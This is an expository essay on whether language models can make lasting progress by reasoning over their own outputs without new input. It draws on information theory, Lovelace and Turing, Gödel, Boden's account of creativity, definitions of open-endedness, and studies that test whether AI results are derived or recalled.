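# Open-ended reasoning without new inputs, and the limits of self-improvement in language models

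## The question and the kinds of input a model can have

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can use its own output as the starting point for more text, and a few lines of code can keep this going indefinitely. Some researchers think a model that works only on its own text soon stalls, with further rounds changing the wording but adding no new content or accuracy. In their view, lasting progress requires new input from people, data, experiments or independent checks.

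The claim matters most for science. Several groups want to build collectives of models that would propose hypotheses, design experiments and write up the results with very little human oversight. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite the risk of a stall as a reason for caution about such plans. If the claim holds in general, no AI can carry on a science by itself, however much computing power it has, because somebody or something must keep giving it new input. If it holds only for some arrangements, whether an AI can do so depends heavily on what "by itself" means.

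### Lovelace's objection and Turing's question

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She said it could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

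Her position was less dismissive than the famous line suggests. In the same notes she pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, provided someone knew the series of operations. Her longest worked example computes the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many parts of mathematics, and the engine uses each number it finds as data for the next. In principle it could continue forever on its own results, producing only correct numbers and eventually reaching ones that no person has seen. It is debatable whether this counts as originating anything, since the formula determines every number in advance.

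Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered Lovelace by asking who could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He also rejected the assumption, which he considered a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Because a mind doesn't see them all at once, working them out can be valuable.

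Later in the paper, Turing turned the objection into a question. A machine might respond for a while to an idea that a person "injects" and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Or it might behave like a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron entering from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. In a pile above the critical size, the same neutron starts a reaction that keeps growing. Turing thought most human minds were sub-critical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them. He thought a small proportion were super-critical, so that one idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical too.

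Turing left out the arithmetic. If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, one injected idea yields 1 + *r* + *r*² + … ideas in all, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With *r* = 0.5 the total is two, and with *r* = 0.9 it is ten. At *r* = 1 or above, the sum has no limit. A small difference in *r* can therefore determine whether the process dies out or continues indefinitely.

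The analogy is incomplete because ideas, unlike neutrons, can be wrong or repeat earlier ones. A growing chain of ideas would also have to be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing results that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. Turing offered no proof in either direction and said he had no very convincing arguments of a positive kind.

### How a language model works

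A modern language model is a neural network, a large web of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and passes on the result. The network takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

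To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose it draws "all". The program adds that word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and now "the" comes out at 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is thus 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a text of any length the rule is the same:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

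Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. So a language model always takes its own output as input, even in the middle of a sentence. The random draws make two runs differ, but they carry no information about the subject of the text.

A language model bases its predictions on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B, a widely used model, has 405 billion of them, and it was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. The context is the text the model can read while it works, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A user can teach a model something by explaining it in the context, but this doesn't change the weights, so the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an exception, in which a model with 27 billion weights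 diagnoses its own failures and then edits the weights behind them without a training run.

Training normally has several stages. In the first and largest, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. Two shorter stages teach the model to follow instructions and to favor the kind of answer that people or other models have rated better.

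The last stage uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a child's arithmetic problem about how many slices there are in two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8. The model writes an attempt, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, 48, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method suits mathematics and other fields where a program can check answers without a person's help.

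Models trained this way usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. It helps because each step becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can use more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

Many systems are now agents, meaning the model can call other programs. It writes a command, such as a web search, and the result comes back into the context as more text. Most of the input a model gets during a task comes this way.

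### Three loops

People use "self-improvement" for at least three processes. In the first, a model with fixed weights rereads its own text and continues from it. Chain-of-thought reasoning is a short loop of this kind. Kong and colleagues study a long one, in which three copies of a model talk for hundreds of rounds with no assigned topic, each reading what the others write.

Self-training is the second loop. A model writes text and is then trained on some or all of it, which changes its weights. The effects, including any mistakes it learns, last because the next version starts from the new weights.

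The third loop changes the system itself: the code around the model, its tools and memory, the training method, or the design of a successor. When such an improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one, researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It is the process behind I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion".

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that names like "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" conflate very different ambitions. The categories also overlap in practice. An agent that saves notes for its next session is rereading its own text, but it has also changed the system that will run next time. The distinction still matters to the argument. If rereading stalls, self-training may not, since it can build a lesson into the weights and rereading cannot. Success in self-training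 on arithmetic would also be little evidence about a system that designs its own successor.

### Five kinds of input

Imagine a mathematician locked in a room. What she can achieve there depends on what else is in the room with her.

She has a library, which corresponds to a language model's training corpus, the text it learned from. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to the company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The sources include web crawls, licensed collections, physical texts, conversations that users allowed the company to use, and text written by other models. The comparison is imperfect because the model cannot look up a page in its corpus and has only what training left in its weights.

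The problem on the desk corresponds to the starting prompt. Besides the question, a prompt can include instructions, worked examples and pages of background. Somebody also had to decide that this problem was worth setting, and a well-chosen question can contain a good part of its answer.

A proof checker stands next to it, a machine that reads a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Real systems can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. A proof checker is an outside check, meaning a test of correctness that does not depend on the model's own judgment. Running a program to see whether it works is also an outside check. A mark out of ten from a second copy of the same model doesn't count, because the copy has the same weights and is likely to miss the same errors. Even a checker that offers no ideas is a great help to someone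 who can produce thousands of attempts, because it throws out the bad ones.

A model may receive observations of the world, such as instrument readings, measurements and the outcomes of experiments. Unlike a proof checker's verdict, which follows from rules fixed beforehand, observations can supply facts that the model could not work out by reasoning alone, such as whether it is raining. An experiment that tests a prediction is both an observation and an outside check.

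A model can also receive hints from people or other sources, including other people's writing found through a web search. Someone might suggest trying a different variable, supply a colleague's paper, or look through a hundred drafts and point to the one worth pursuing. Hints are the hardest input to account for. A researcher who restarts a failed run with a slightly different instruction may not think of this as helping, but the choice of instruction carries information about what went wrong.

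### What "without external input" can mean

Each of these inputs can be present or absent, so two people who both describe a system as working without external input may mean different setups. Kong and colleagues call a loop closed when the models exchange no information with their environment. Their models have only what they learned in training and a short opening instruction. Chen and colleagues use the term for a loop in which no human reviews the improvements. A system could meet that definition while still using a checker and receiving new information from its environment.

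*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) uses a definition that sounds stricter, since its closed system has no inputs or outputs. Schaul asks the reader to imagine a circle of philosophers who talk undisturbed for millennia. His more concrete example is a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when he wrote. He places a proof checker and a collection of statements to prove inside this system's boundary. He may draw the boundary where he likes, but the two cases differ a great deal, because the philosophers have only one another's opinions to go on. Schaul remarks that the mathematical example avoids most of the difficulty of getting good feedback.

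A system can also receive input without any people involved. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) distinguish autonomy from isolation in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. An autonomous scientific system could read instruments and run experiments without human involvement. A chess program can generate every game it learns from, but the rules of chess, which it does not set, still determine who won.

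In the strict sense, a closed loop is a process that receives no text, data, observation or judgement from outside once it has started. The mathematician would still have her library and her problem, but no checker, window or visitors. Much of the work described as self-sufficient does not meet this standard. The self-editing model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* works from its own graded answers, and the grades are a judgement. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which a model sets itself problems and solves them with "no curated training data", but people still design the prompts by hand, and in some versions an external test verifies the answers.

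That method also begins with a trained model, as does every method of this kind. Even the "zero-data" approaches in the survey by Chen and colleagues start from a base model, which has already been through the first stage of training. A game-playing program such as AlphaZero can learn from scratch because the rules of the game supply all the correction it needs, but a language model that hasn't been trained on any text has random weights and produces noise.

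A language model in a closed loop still draws on trillions of tokens of mostly human writing, and the open question is how much anyone can get out of that data without new input. The data contains more than facts. Anthropic lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the contents of its corpus, so a model that chooses between its own drafts may be relying on judgements that other people made earlier.

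## The argument that thinking alone adds no information

The most ambitious case for a stall comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. If it works, nobody needs to run an experiment, because the conclusion would hold for every model however large. It goes like this:

1. A closed loop only processes what it already holds.
2. Processing cannot add information about anything outside.
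3. Progress requires added information.
4. So a closed loop cannot progress.

DeVilling (2025) summarizes the argument in *The Mirror Loop*, writing that systems without new evidence "conserve their ignorance". The first premise is true by definition, as long as "what it holds" includes the model's weights as well as the text in its context window. The second is a theorem, but the third is problematic.

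### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result. We start with one bit of uncertainty and have about 0.47 bits left after the report, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin.

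Now the witness tells a friend, who also garbles one report in ten. The friend's version is right 82% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits. The friend may think about the report all night and write a long account of the toss, but the account can never carry more than 0.53 bits, because everything in it about the coin came through the witness. This is the data-processing inequality. If X affects Z only through Y, then

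I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The proof takes two lines. We can split the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know Y, Z gives no further information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so the inequality follows.

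For a language model, X is some fact about the world, Y is the weights and context when the closed loop starts, and Z is everything the model writes after that. However long the model writes, its text can't carry more information about X than the weights and context did at the start. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, says that processing is useful for many things, including making a calculation tractable, but can't "create information out of thin air".

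This version of the theorem deals in averages over random quantities, which makes it awkward for mathematics. A theorem is either true or not, and there is nothing random about it, so by this measure it contains no information at all. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a counterpart that works for individual objects, such as one particular text and one particular fact. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. The mutual information of x and y is then

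I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

or the number of bits we save by describing the two together. A novel and its translation have a lot of mutual information, and a novel and a telephone directory have almost none. Levin (1984), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, showed that no computation on x can raise its information about y by more than a constant. He compared the attempt to torturing an uninformed witness.

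In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the constant that bounds the gain is the length of the program that does the processing, since a program can have information built into it. A language model with a nearly empty context can write pages about French history without creating any of the facts, because they were already in its weights. This appears to break the theorem if you count only the information in the prompt.

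### What sampling adds

A model's random draws add new information in one sense. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) points out that a message which can branch into several different messages generates information, because a reader can't predict which branch will come. But the branching generates no information about anything earlier in the chain. If a model doesn't know the capital of a country, a thousand samples may name a hundred cities, and the spread of answers is no evidence about which is right.

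Levin makes the same distinction in *Forbidden Information*, using dice. No algorithm can produce long strings that can't be compressed to half their length, but dice do so easily. Yet the chance that a random string contains *k* bits of information about a specific target is only about one in 2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A system that did hit the target could not tell from the dice that it had.

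Random variation is useful to a system that can recognize a good answer, because it lets the system make different attempts instead of repeating the same one. Any evidence for choosing among those attempts has to come from something other than the randomness, possibly from facts and rules the system already has.

### Deduction and search

In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to find the primes. One of these numbers, RSA-260, has 260 digits. The number determines its two factors, so in the information-theoretic sense anyone who had the list also had the factors. But nobody managed to find them until September 2026, when an engineer named Eric Lu did.

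Lu factored RSA-260 using a known method, the general number field sieve, on software that he had tuned with the help of AI coding agents. The calculation took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over enough machines to finish in roughly two weeks, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that checking the answer takes one division. The sieve received no new facts about RSA-260 while it ran and added no information to what the number already determined, but people didn't know the factors until the calculation finished.

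So the third premise is false as it stands. Mathematics has many more counterexamples. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes a proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof used no measurements of the world.

A proof checker's verdict follows from the proof and fixed rules, so in information-theoretic terms it adds nothing. This answers the objection that these successes depend on checking, and that a check is a kind of input. Proof checkers are still useful, so information in this sense is the wrong measure of whether a model can improve by reasoning alone.

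A result about search in Levin's 1984 paper supports the same conclusion. Levin described a fixed procedure for any problem where a fast program can check a proposed answer. If an answer exists, the procedure finds one as fast as any other method could, up to a constant factor. It tries candidates in increasing order of the length of a program that prints the candidate plus the logarithm of that program's running time, so answers that short, fast programs can print come first. The constant factor can be enormous, which makes the procedure impractical, but the procedure needs only the problem and enough time, with no hints or further data.

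Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to repair the theory by including limits on computing power in the definition of information. One of their motivating cases is the game-playing program AlphaZero. Its trained network takes up megabytes and plays chess better than any person, but in the classical sense it contains hardly more information than the rules of chess and the training method, which are short. They define "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data, excluding whatever looks like noise to that observer. Unlike the classical quantities, epiplexity can grow through computation alone.

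One of their experiments uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbors. The team ran three such rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly reached the best possible predictions because there was little to learn. They made no progress with rule 30, whose output was effectively noise to them. With rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power and learned a good deal of structure.

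The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation to run. So computation by itself can produce material worth learning from, but it can just as easily produce something trivial or useless. The models learned about the automaton, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

### Accessible information

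Zenil and colleagues take a simpler approach, keeping mutual information unchanged and distinguishing what the evidence contains from what a limited procedure can extract from it. Let M be what we want to know, D the data and B our background knowledge. The accessible information at a budget *b* is the most information about M that the output of any procedure within that budget can carry. It never decreases as the budget grows, and it never exceeds I(M; D, B), the total information about M in the evidence.

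Their example is a row of *n* positions, exactly one of which has a mark. Say *n* is 1,024 and every position is equally likely. The complete row tells us where the mark is, which is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. But a learner who can inspect only *b* positions will find the mark with probability *b*/*n*. Otherwise, the learner still has *n* − *b* positions to choose from. On average, then, the learner obtains

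log₂ *n* − ((*n* − *b*)/*n*) log₂(*n* − *b*) bits.

| Positions inspected | Chance of finding the mark | Information obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 bits |
| 256 | 25% | 2.8 bits |
| 512 | 50% | 5.5 bits |
| 768 | 75% | 8.0 bits |
| 1,023 | 99.9% | 10 bits |

The last row reaches the full 10 bits because a learner who has ruled out 1,023 positions knows that the mark is in the one that remains. The set of positions never changed, so the maximum stayed at 10 bits.

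A sceptic may fairly object that inspecting a position looks more like observation than thought, but the example also works with pure calculation. Suppose exactly one whole number from 1 to 1,024 passes an arithmetical test that takes an hour per number. The learner has all the evidence from the start and lacks only time. After 256 hours of calculation, the learner has the same 2.8 bits.

Zenil and colleagues conclude that the data-processing inequality can't be used to choose between methods. A theorem prover and a program that guesses at random both obey it, and it doesn't indicate which will find anything.

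### What reasoning cannot supply

The argument does hold for facts that the evidence leaves open. If someone tosses a coin in a sealed room, nothing in a model's weights or context depends on how it lands, so their mutual information with the outcome is zero and stays zero however long the model reasons. If the evidence bears on a fact without settling it, careful reasoning can extract all the information the evidence contains about that fact, but no more.

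Sometimes two explanations fit the same data. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a drug recovered more often. The drug may work, or doctors may have given it mostly to healthier patients. If both explanations predict exactly the same records, no analysis of the records can distinguish them. A trial that assigns the drug at random can, because its results depend on which explanation is true, but someone or something has to run the trial to get those results.

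Reasoning from existing data can predict the results of some experiments that no one has performed. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead from orbits they have already measured. For many other questions, such as how a new molecule will behave in water, the known laws may determine much of the answer, but the calculation is too long for anyone to finish, so researchers have to measure the result instead.

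Zenil and colleagues distinguish two ways a learner can be open-ended. It is computationally open if it can keep enlarging its search, for instance by considering longer programs or finding better ways to represent a problem. This uncovers consequences of evidence it already has. It is empirically open if it can keep acquiring new measurements, interventions or independently verified results, which change the evidence itself. Scientists alternate between the two, using theory to design experiments and then working out what the results imply. A closed loop rules out empirical openness, but the data-processing inequality does not imply that it rules out computational openness.

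### The perfect reasoner

DeVilling makes the much stronger claim that "even a perfect reasoner with infinite weights" would be stuck if it had only its own earlier outputs to work with. He argues that each round applies the same function to the last round's result, so without outside disturbance the process must converge to a fixed point, a text that the next round leaves unchanged.

Applying a function repeatedly doesn't necessarily lead to a fixed point. Repeatedly adding one never reaches a fixed point, and neither does Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers. Convergence requires a further condition, such as each round bringing different starting texts closer together. A real model has a finite context, so without random draws it would eventually repeat itself. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible contexts, so this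 limit alone would allow the model to keep producing new text for longer than the universe will last.

A perfect reasoner might well gain nothing from further thought, though for a different reason. If it sees every consequence of what it knows at once, it has nothing left to work out. If the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, such a reasoner would have had it in 1859, when Riemann posed the hypothesis. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that human minds work this way, and the assumption is no better as a description of language models.

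DeVilling exempts chess programs and theorem provers because rules or axioms constrain each step. But the rules of chess don't change during a game and supply no new evidence. If following fixed rules is enough for progress, a language model that has learned the rules of algebra could also make progress by applying them, provided it applies them correctly. Experiments are needed to find out whether models can do this reliably enough over many steps, and DeVilling ran one on three small models.

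### Gödel and the halting problem

DeVilling also appeals to two theorems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. If a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then there are statements it can neither prove nor refute, and it can't prove its own consistency. DeVilling takes this as a sign that self-evaluation without outside constraint ends in circularity or incompleteness.

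An incomplete system doesn't have to stall. A formal system for arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, so a program that lists them will never run out. The logic of the proof checker Lean is also subject to Gödel's theorems, so they can't explain why a model would get stuck without a proof checker and recover with one. Löb's theorem, which DeVilling also cites, is closer to his concern. It implies that a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. That limits how far a system can prove its own soundness, but it doesn't prevent the system from proving new theorems.

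Gödel's work sets a limit on any reasoner that sticks to one set of axioms. *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* concludes that there can never be a "theory of everything" for all of mathematics. Getting past the limit requires new axioms, and Gödel believed that people would keep finding them by reflecting on what mathematical concepts mean, in a way no machine could imitate.

Levin is doubtful. He notes that Gödel's theorem only rules out completing arithmetic by an algorithm, so some other method might work. Some artificial systems have no algorithmic completion, but a series of coin flips would complete them with 99% probability. Levin proved that coin flips can't do the same for ordinary arithmetic, because any completion would contain a large amount of information about one specific number that no program can compute. He then postulates that no physical process can obtain much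 information of this sort, though he admits that this can't be proved. If he is right, human mathematicians have the same limit as machines, and machines couldn't get past it by asking them for help.

The halting problem supports DeVilling even less. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. DeVilling concedes that his loop "is not a halting problem", since models do stop, and claims only a similarity of structure. But Turing's result means that we can't guarantee that every closed computation will settle into a fixed point or a cycle within a number of steps we could calculate in advance. If we could, we would be able to solve the halting problem by running any program for that many steps and seeing whether it had stopped. Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, however, which a model confined to a finite context doesn't have, so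 the theorem gives no grounds for predicting whether the model will stall.

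## What counts as a new result

Whether a model has stalled depends on what counts as new, and people in this debate use "new" in at least four senses. A sentence may be new only in its wording. A result may be new to the system that produced it, or new to the world. An idea may also be new in kind, meaning that the established way of thinking about its subject could not accommodate it.

A result can be new and correct but of no interest. Anyone can multiply two random 50-digit numbers and get a product that almost certainly nobody has written down before. Finding a result that matters is harder, according to RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), and researchers judge what matters partly by taste and fashion. Written in mid-2025, the piece predicts years of argument over whether AI results are important and how much of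 the credit belongs to the model.

### Boden's types of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to whoever had it, and H-creative, for "historical", if nobody had it before. BACON, a family of programs begun in the 1970s, found Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law in data that scientists had recorded centuries earlier. Those results were only P-creative, but they still count as evidence against a stall, because a system that keeps finding results that are new to it is making progress.

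Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump.
- Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting, and finds out what its rules allow.
- Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. If every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene can't be a ring. Friedrich Kekulé dropped that rule, which opened up a whole field of chemistry.

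Exploring and transforming are hard to separate because even a small rule change permits something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental. Boden classes BACON as exploratory because its programmers told it to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. The early physicists' greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics describes nature at all.

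In 2009 Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers. A program could combine stored concepts forever, but picking out the interesting combinations required knowledge of the world that no program had. Language models have since learned a great deal of that knowledge from text, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

Many people raise Lovelace's objection against the transformational type in particular. Boden replies that a program may include rules for changing its own rules. One of her examples comes from the University of Sussex, where researchers used an evolutionary program to develop electronic oscillators in real hardware but ended up with a primitive radio receiver, which picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Its behavior depended on a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The example shows that an artificial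 system can acquire a capacity its designers never planned, but this one did so through physical contact with its surroundings, which a closed loop does not have.

### A definition of open-endedness

Boden's types describe single ideas, whereas a stall is a property of a sequence. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define when a sequence of outputs is open-ended from the point of view of a particular observer. The observer has seen the first *t* outputs and uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the error and E its average over any randomness in the system. The sequence is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a still later output *T*′ with

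E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

So something harder to predict is always on its way. The sequence is learnable if, for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

which means that seeing more of the history always improves the prediction. An open-ended system meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues also give a version in terms of compression, in which later outputs take more bits to describe but a longer history shortens the description.

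White noise on a television screen fails on novelty because a viewer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the tenth. A clock also fails on novelty, since anyone who has learned how it runs can predict every later reading exactly. If someone keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, each switch is a surprise, but the earlier kinds don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

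Whether a list of ever larger primes is open-ended depends on the observer. Someone with enough computing time can work out every entry and is never surprised. Someone who knows only the average spacing between primes, which is about 14 near a million and about 230 near 10¹⁰⁰, has to estimate later entries. The errors in these estimates grow with the distance ahead and shrink as the observer sees more of the list. The list is therefore open-ended for this observer, at least under a weaker version of the definition that allows occasional exceptions.

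A simpler case shows why that verdict is uncomfortable. A system tosses a fair coin repeatedly and reports the total number of heads so far. After *t* tosses, the best prediction of the total after *T* tosses has an average squared error of (*T* − *t*)/4. This error rises with *T* and falls with *t*, so the running total passes both tests, even though it only counts random tosses. To an observer who scores predictions of each toss separately, the same process is white noise. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose what to score, provided the choice comes before any knowledge of the system, and they treat that choice as the observer's idea of what is interesting. Their definition therefore still depends on a judgement about what is interesting, which the observer makes in choosing the error measure.

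Hughes and colleagues intend the definition to cover biological evolution, which fits it well. Someone who had seen only the earliest animals would do badly at predicting fish and worse at predicting whales. Later fossils would help a lot, because each generation differs only slightly from the one before. Nobody can check that this continues forever, so the definition also allows open-endedness over a limited period. For example, AdA, an agent trained on billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training before its progress leveled off.

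An observer can also be too weak to learn from a system's output. A Go expert can learn from AlphaZero's games, but at some point an average player no longer can. A closed loop might likewise keep making discoveries that look like noise to the people watching it.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended by this definition. A model trained to imitate a fixed dataset has a fixed distribution of outputs, and an observer who has learned that distribution has nothing more to learn. This argument works for separate samples from an unchanging model, but it is weaker for a model that builds on results in its own context. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model could in principle recombine concepts in an open-ended way, given some external measure of validity. The argument is also weaker for models trained by reinforcement learning, which no longer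 simply imitate a dataset.

The definition doesn't require outside input. A system can be its own observer, as in Hughes and colleagues' example of a person who has a series of sudden insights, each building on the last.

### The recombination objection

The common objection that language models only recombine what people have already written is meaningful only if we specify the pieces, since every English text recombines letters and punctuation. Even if the pieces are whole ideas, the limit is loose. Ten thousand ideas can form about 167 billion sets of three, so a system could recombine them for a very long time without running out. The difficulty, as Boden argued, is finding the few combinations worth having.

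Human discovery also depends on recombination. Boden counts analogy as combinational, and says that even Watson and Crick spent most of their time exploring spaces that their rare transformations had opened up. Her own example of a transformation, Kekulé's discovery of the benzene ring, is partly a combination. In the story that the RAND commentary repeats, he thought of the ring after daydreaming about a snake eating its own tail, and he was already familiar with both snakes and carbon chains.

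This reply doesn't settle the matter, because people may also do something else. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, borrow a distinction between interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation. Interpolation looks between known examples, extrapolation looks beyond them, and hyperpolation looks outside the dimensions they share. If the examples all lie on a flat sheet, for instance, extending the sheet never reaches a point above it. They think today's agents interpolate and extrapolate but do not hyperpolate. For example, GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions, which they class as extrapolation.

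To test the objection, a critic would have to fix the pieces and the permitted ways of combining them in advance, then name a kind of result that no such combination can produce. Classifying results after they appear doesn't test the objection, because almost any discovery looks like a combination once someone has explained it. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention experiments that train a model on examples in *n* dimensions and test it in *n* + 1. They doubt that anyone could design such tests for every field, because choosing the extra dimension is itself a creative act.

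Another test would be to train a model only on text from before 1865, when Kekulé published the ring structure of benzene, and give it the chemical evidence of the time. If it proposed a ring, the claim that models "only recombine" would no longer distinguish them from Kekulé. A failure would be harder to interpret, because so little text survives from the period that the model might simply be weak. The experimenters would also have to write a prompt that didn't hint at the answer.

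### Derived or remembered

A result that looks original may be recalled from the training data. Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that whether a lemma is evidence of reasoning or of copying depends on whether the model derived it or the training data contain a near-duplicate. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because the major commercial developers keep their data private. Even if outsiders had access, a search could miss the same result in another language or notation. Mossel describes how mistaken claims of novelty spread when a model reports that it searched for a result and could not find it, and the user takes this as proof that the result is new.

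Mossel proposes that anyone who credits an AI with a discovery should publish the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model and the complete transcript. IBM has released the first three for its Granite models. The transcript would reveal any hints from people, and the training data would show whether the answer was already there. Mossel also wants researchers to report failed attempts, since one success in a thousand tries is weaker evidence of a model's ability than one in two.

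Mossel holds that without this disclosure, claims that models reason are not refutable and so not scientific. This is too strong for some cases. A program can generate a new arithmetic problem whose answer is in no document. If a proof of a famous open problem had already been published, specialists would very probably have noticed. In both cases the model could still have taken the method from a textbook, so it may have derived the answer using a remembered method. Mossel's worry applies most strongly to obscure results, because nobody has been looking for earlier publications of them.

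Mossel suggests, among other things, comparing how models perform on older knowledge and on knowledge that people derived later. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), a study of this general kind, tested whether models can solve research problems from their weights alone. A model rewrote the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as problem statements that left out the solutions. A second model, the solver, saw only the problem statement and proposed a method, which it revised in response to its own criticism and that of an external critic, usually a different model. The solver had no web search and no further training. Together, the solver and its critics formed a closed loop that started from a training corpus and a prompt.

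A language model then graded the proposals. A proposal succeeded if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both feasibility and completeness, and it counted as a rediscovery if it also matched the published approach. The best solver, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70–74% of the problems, depending on the external critic, and rediscovered the published solution on 17–19%. The other two solvers, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, succeeded on 31–44% and rediscovered the published solution on 6–8%. All three models date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

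The numbers don't establish Mishra and colleagues' conclusion that the models were solving problems and not merely recalling solutions, because a proposal that differs from one paper may match another. In one of their examples, the problem was to make a network's confidence estimates more reliable. The published paper used an unusual method from brain-inspired computing, while two models proposed well-known statistical methods. Those proposals were sound and did not match the paper, but they were hardly new. The success rate also depends on the grader. With a different grader, the best solver's score rose from 74% to 84% and Mistral-24B's from 35% to 50%, while the rediscovery rates barely changed.

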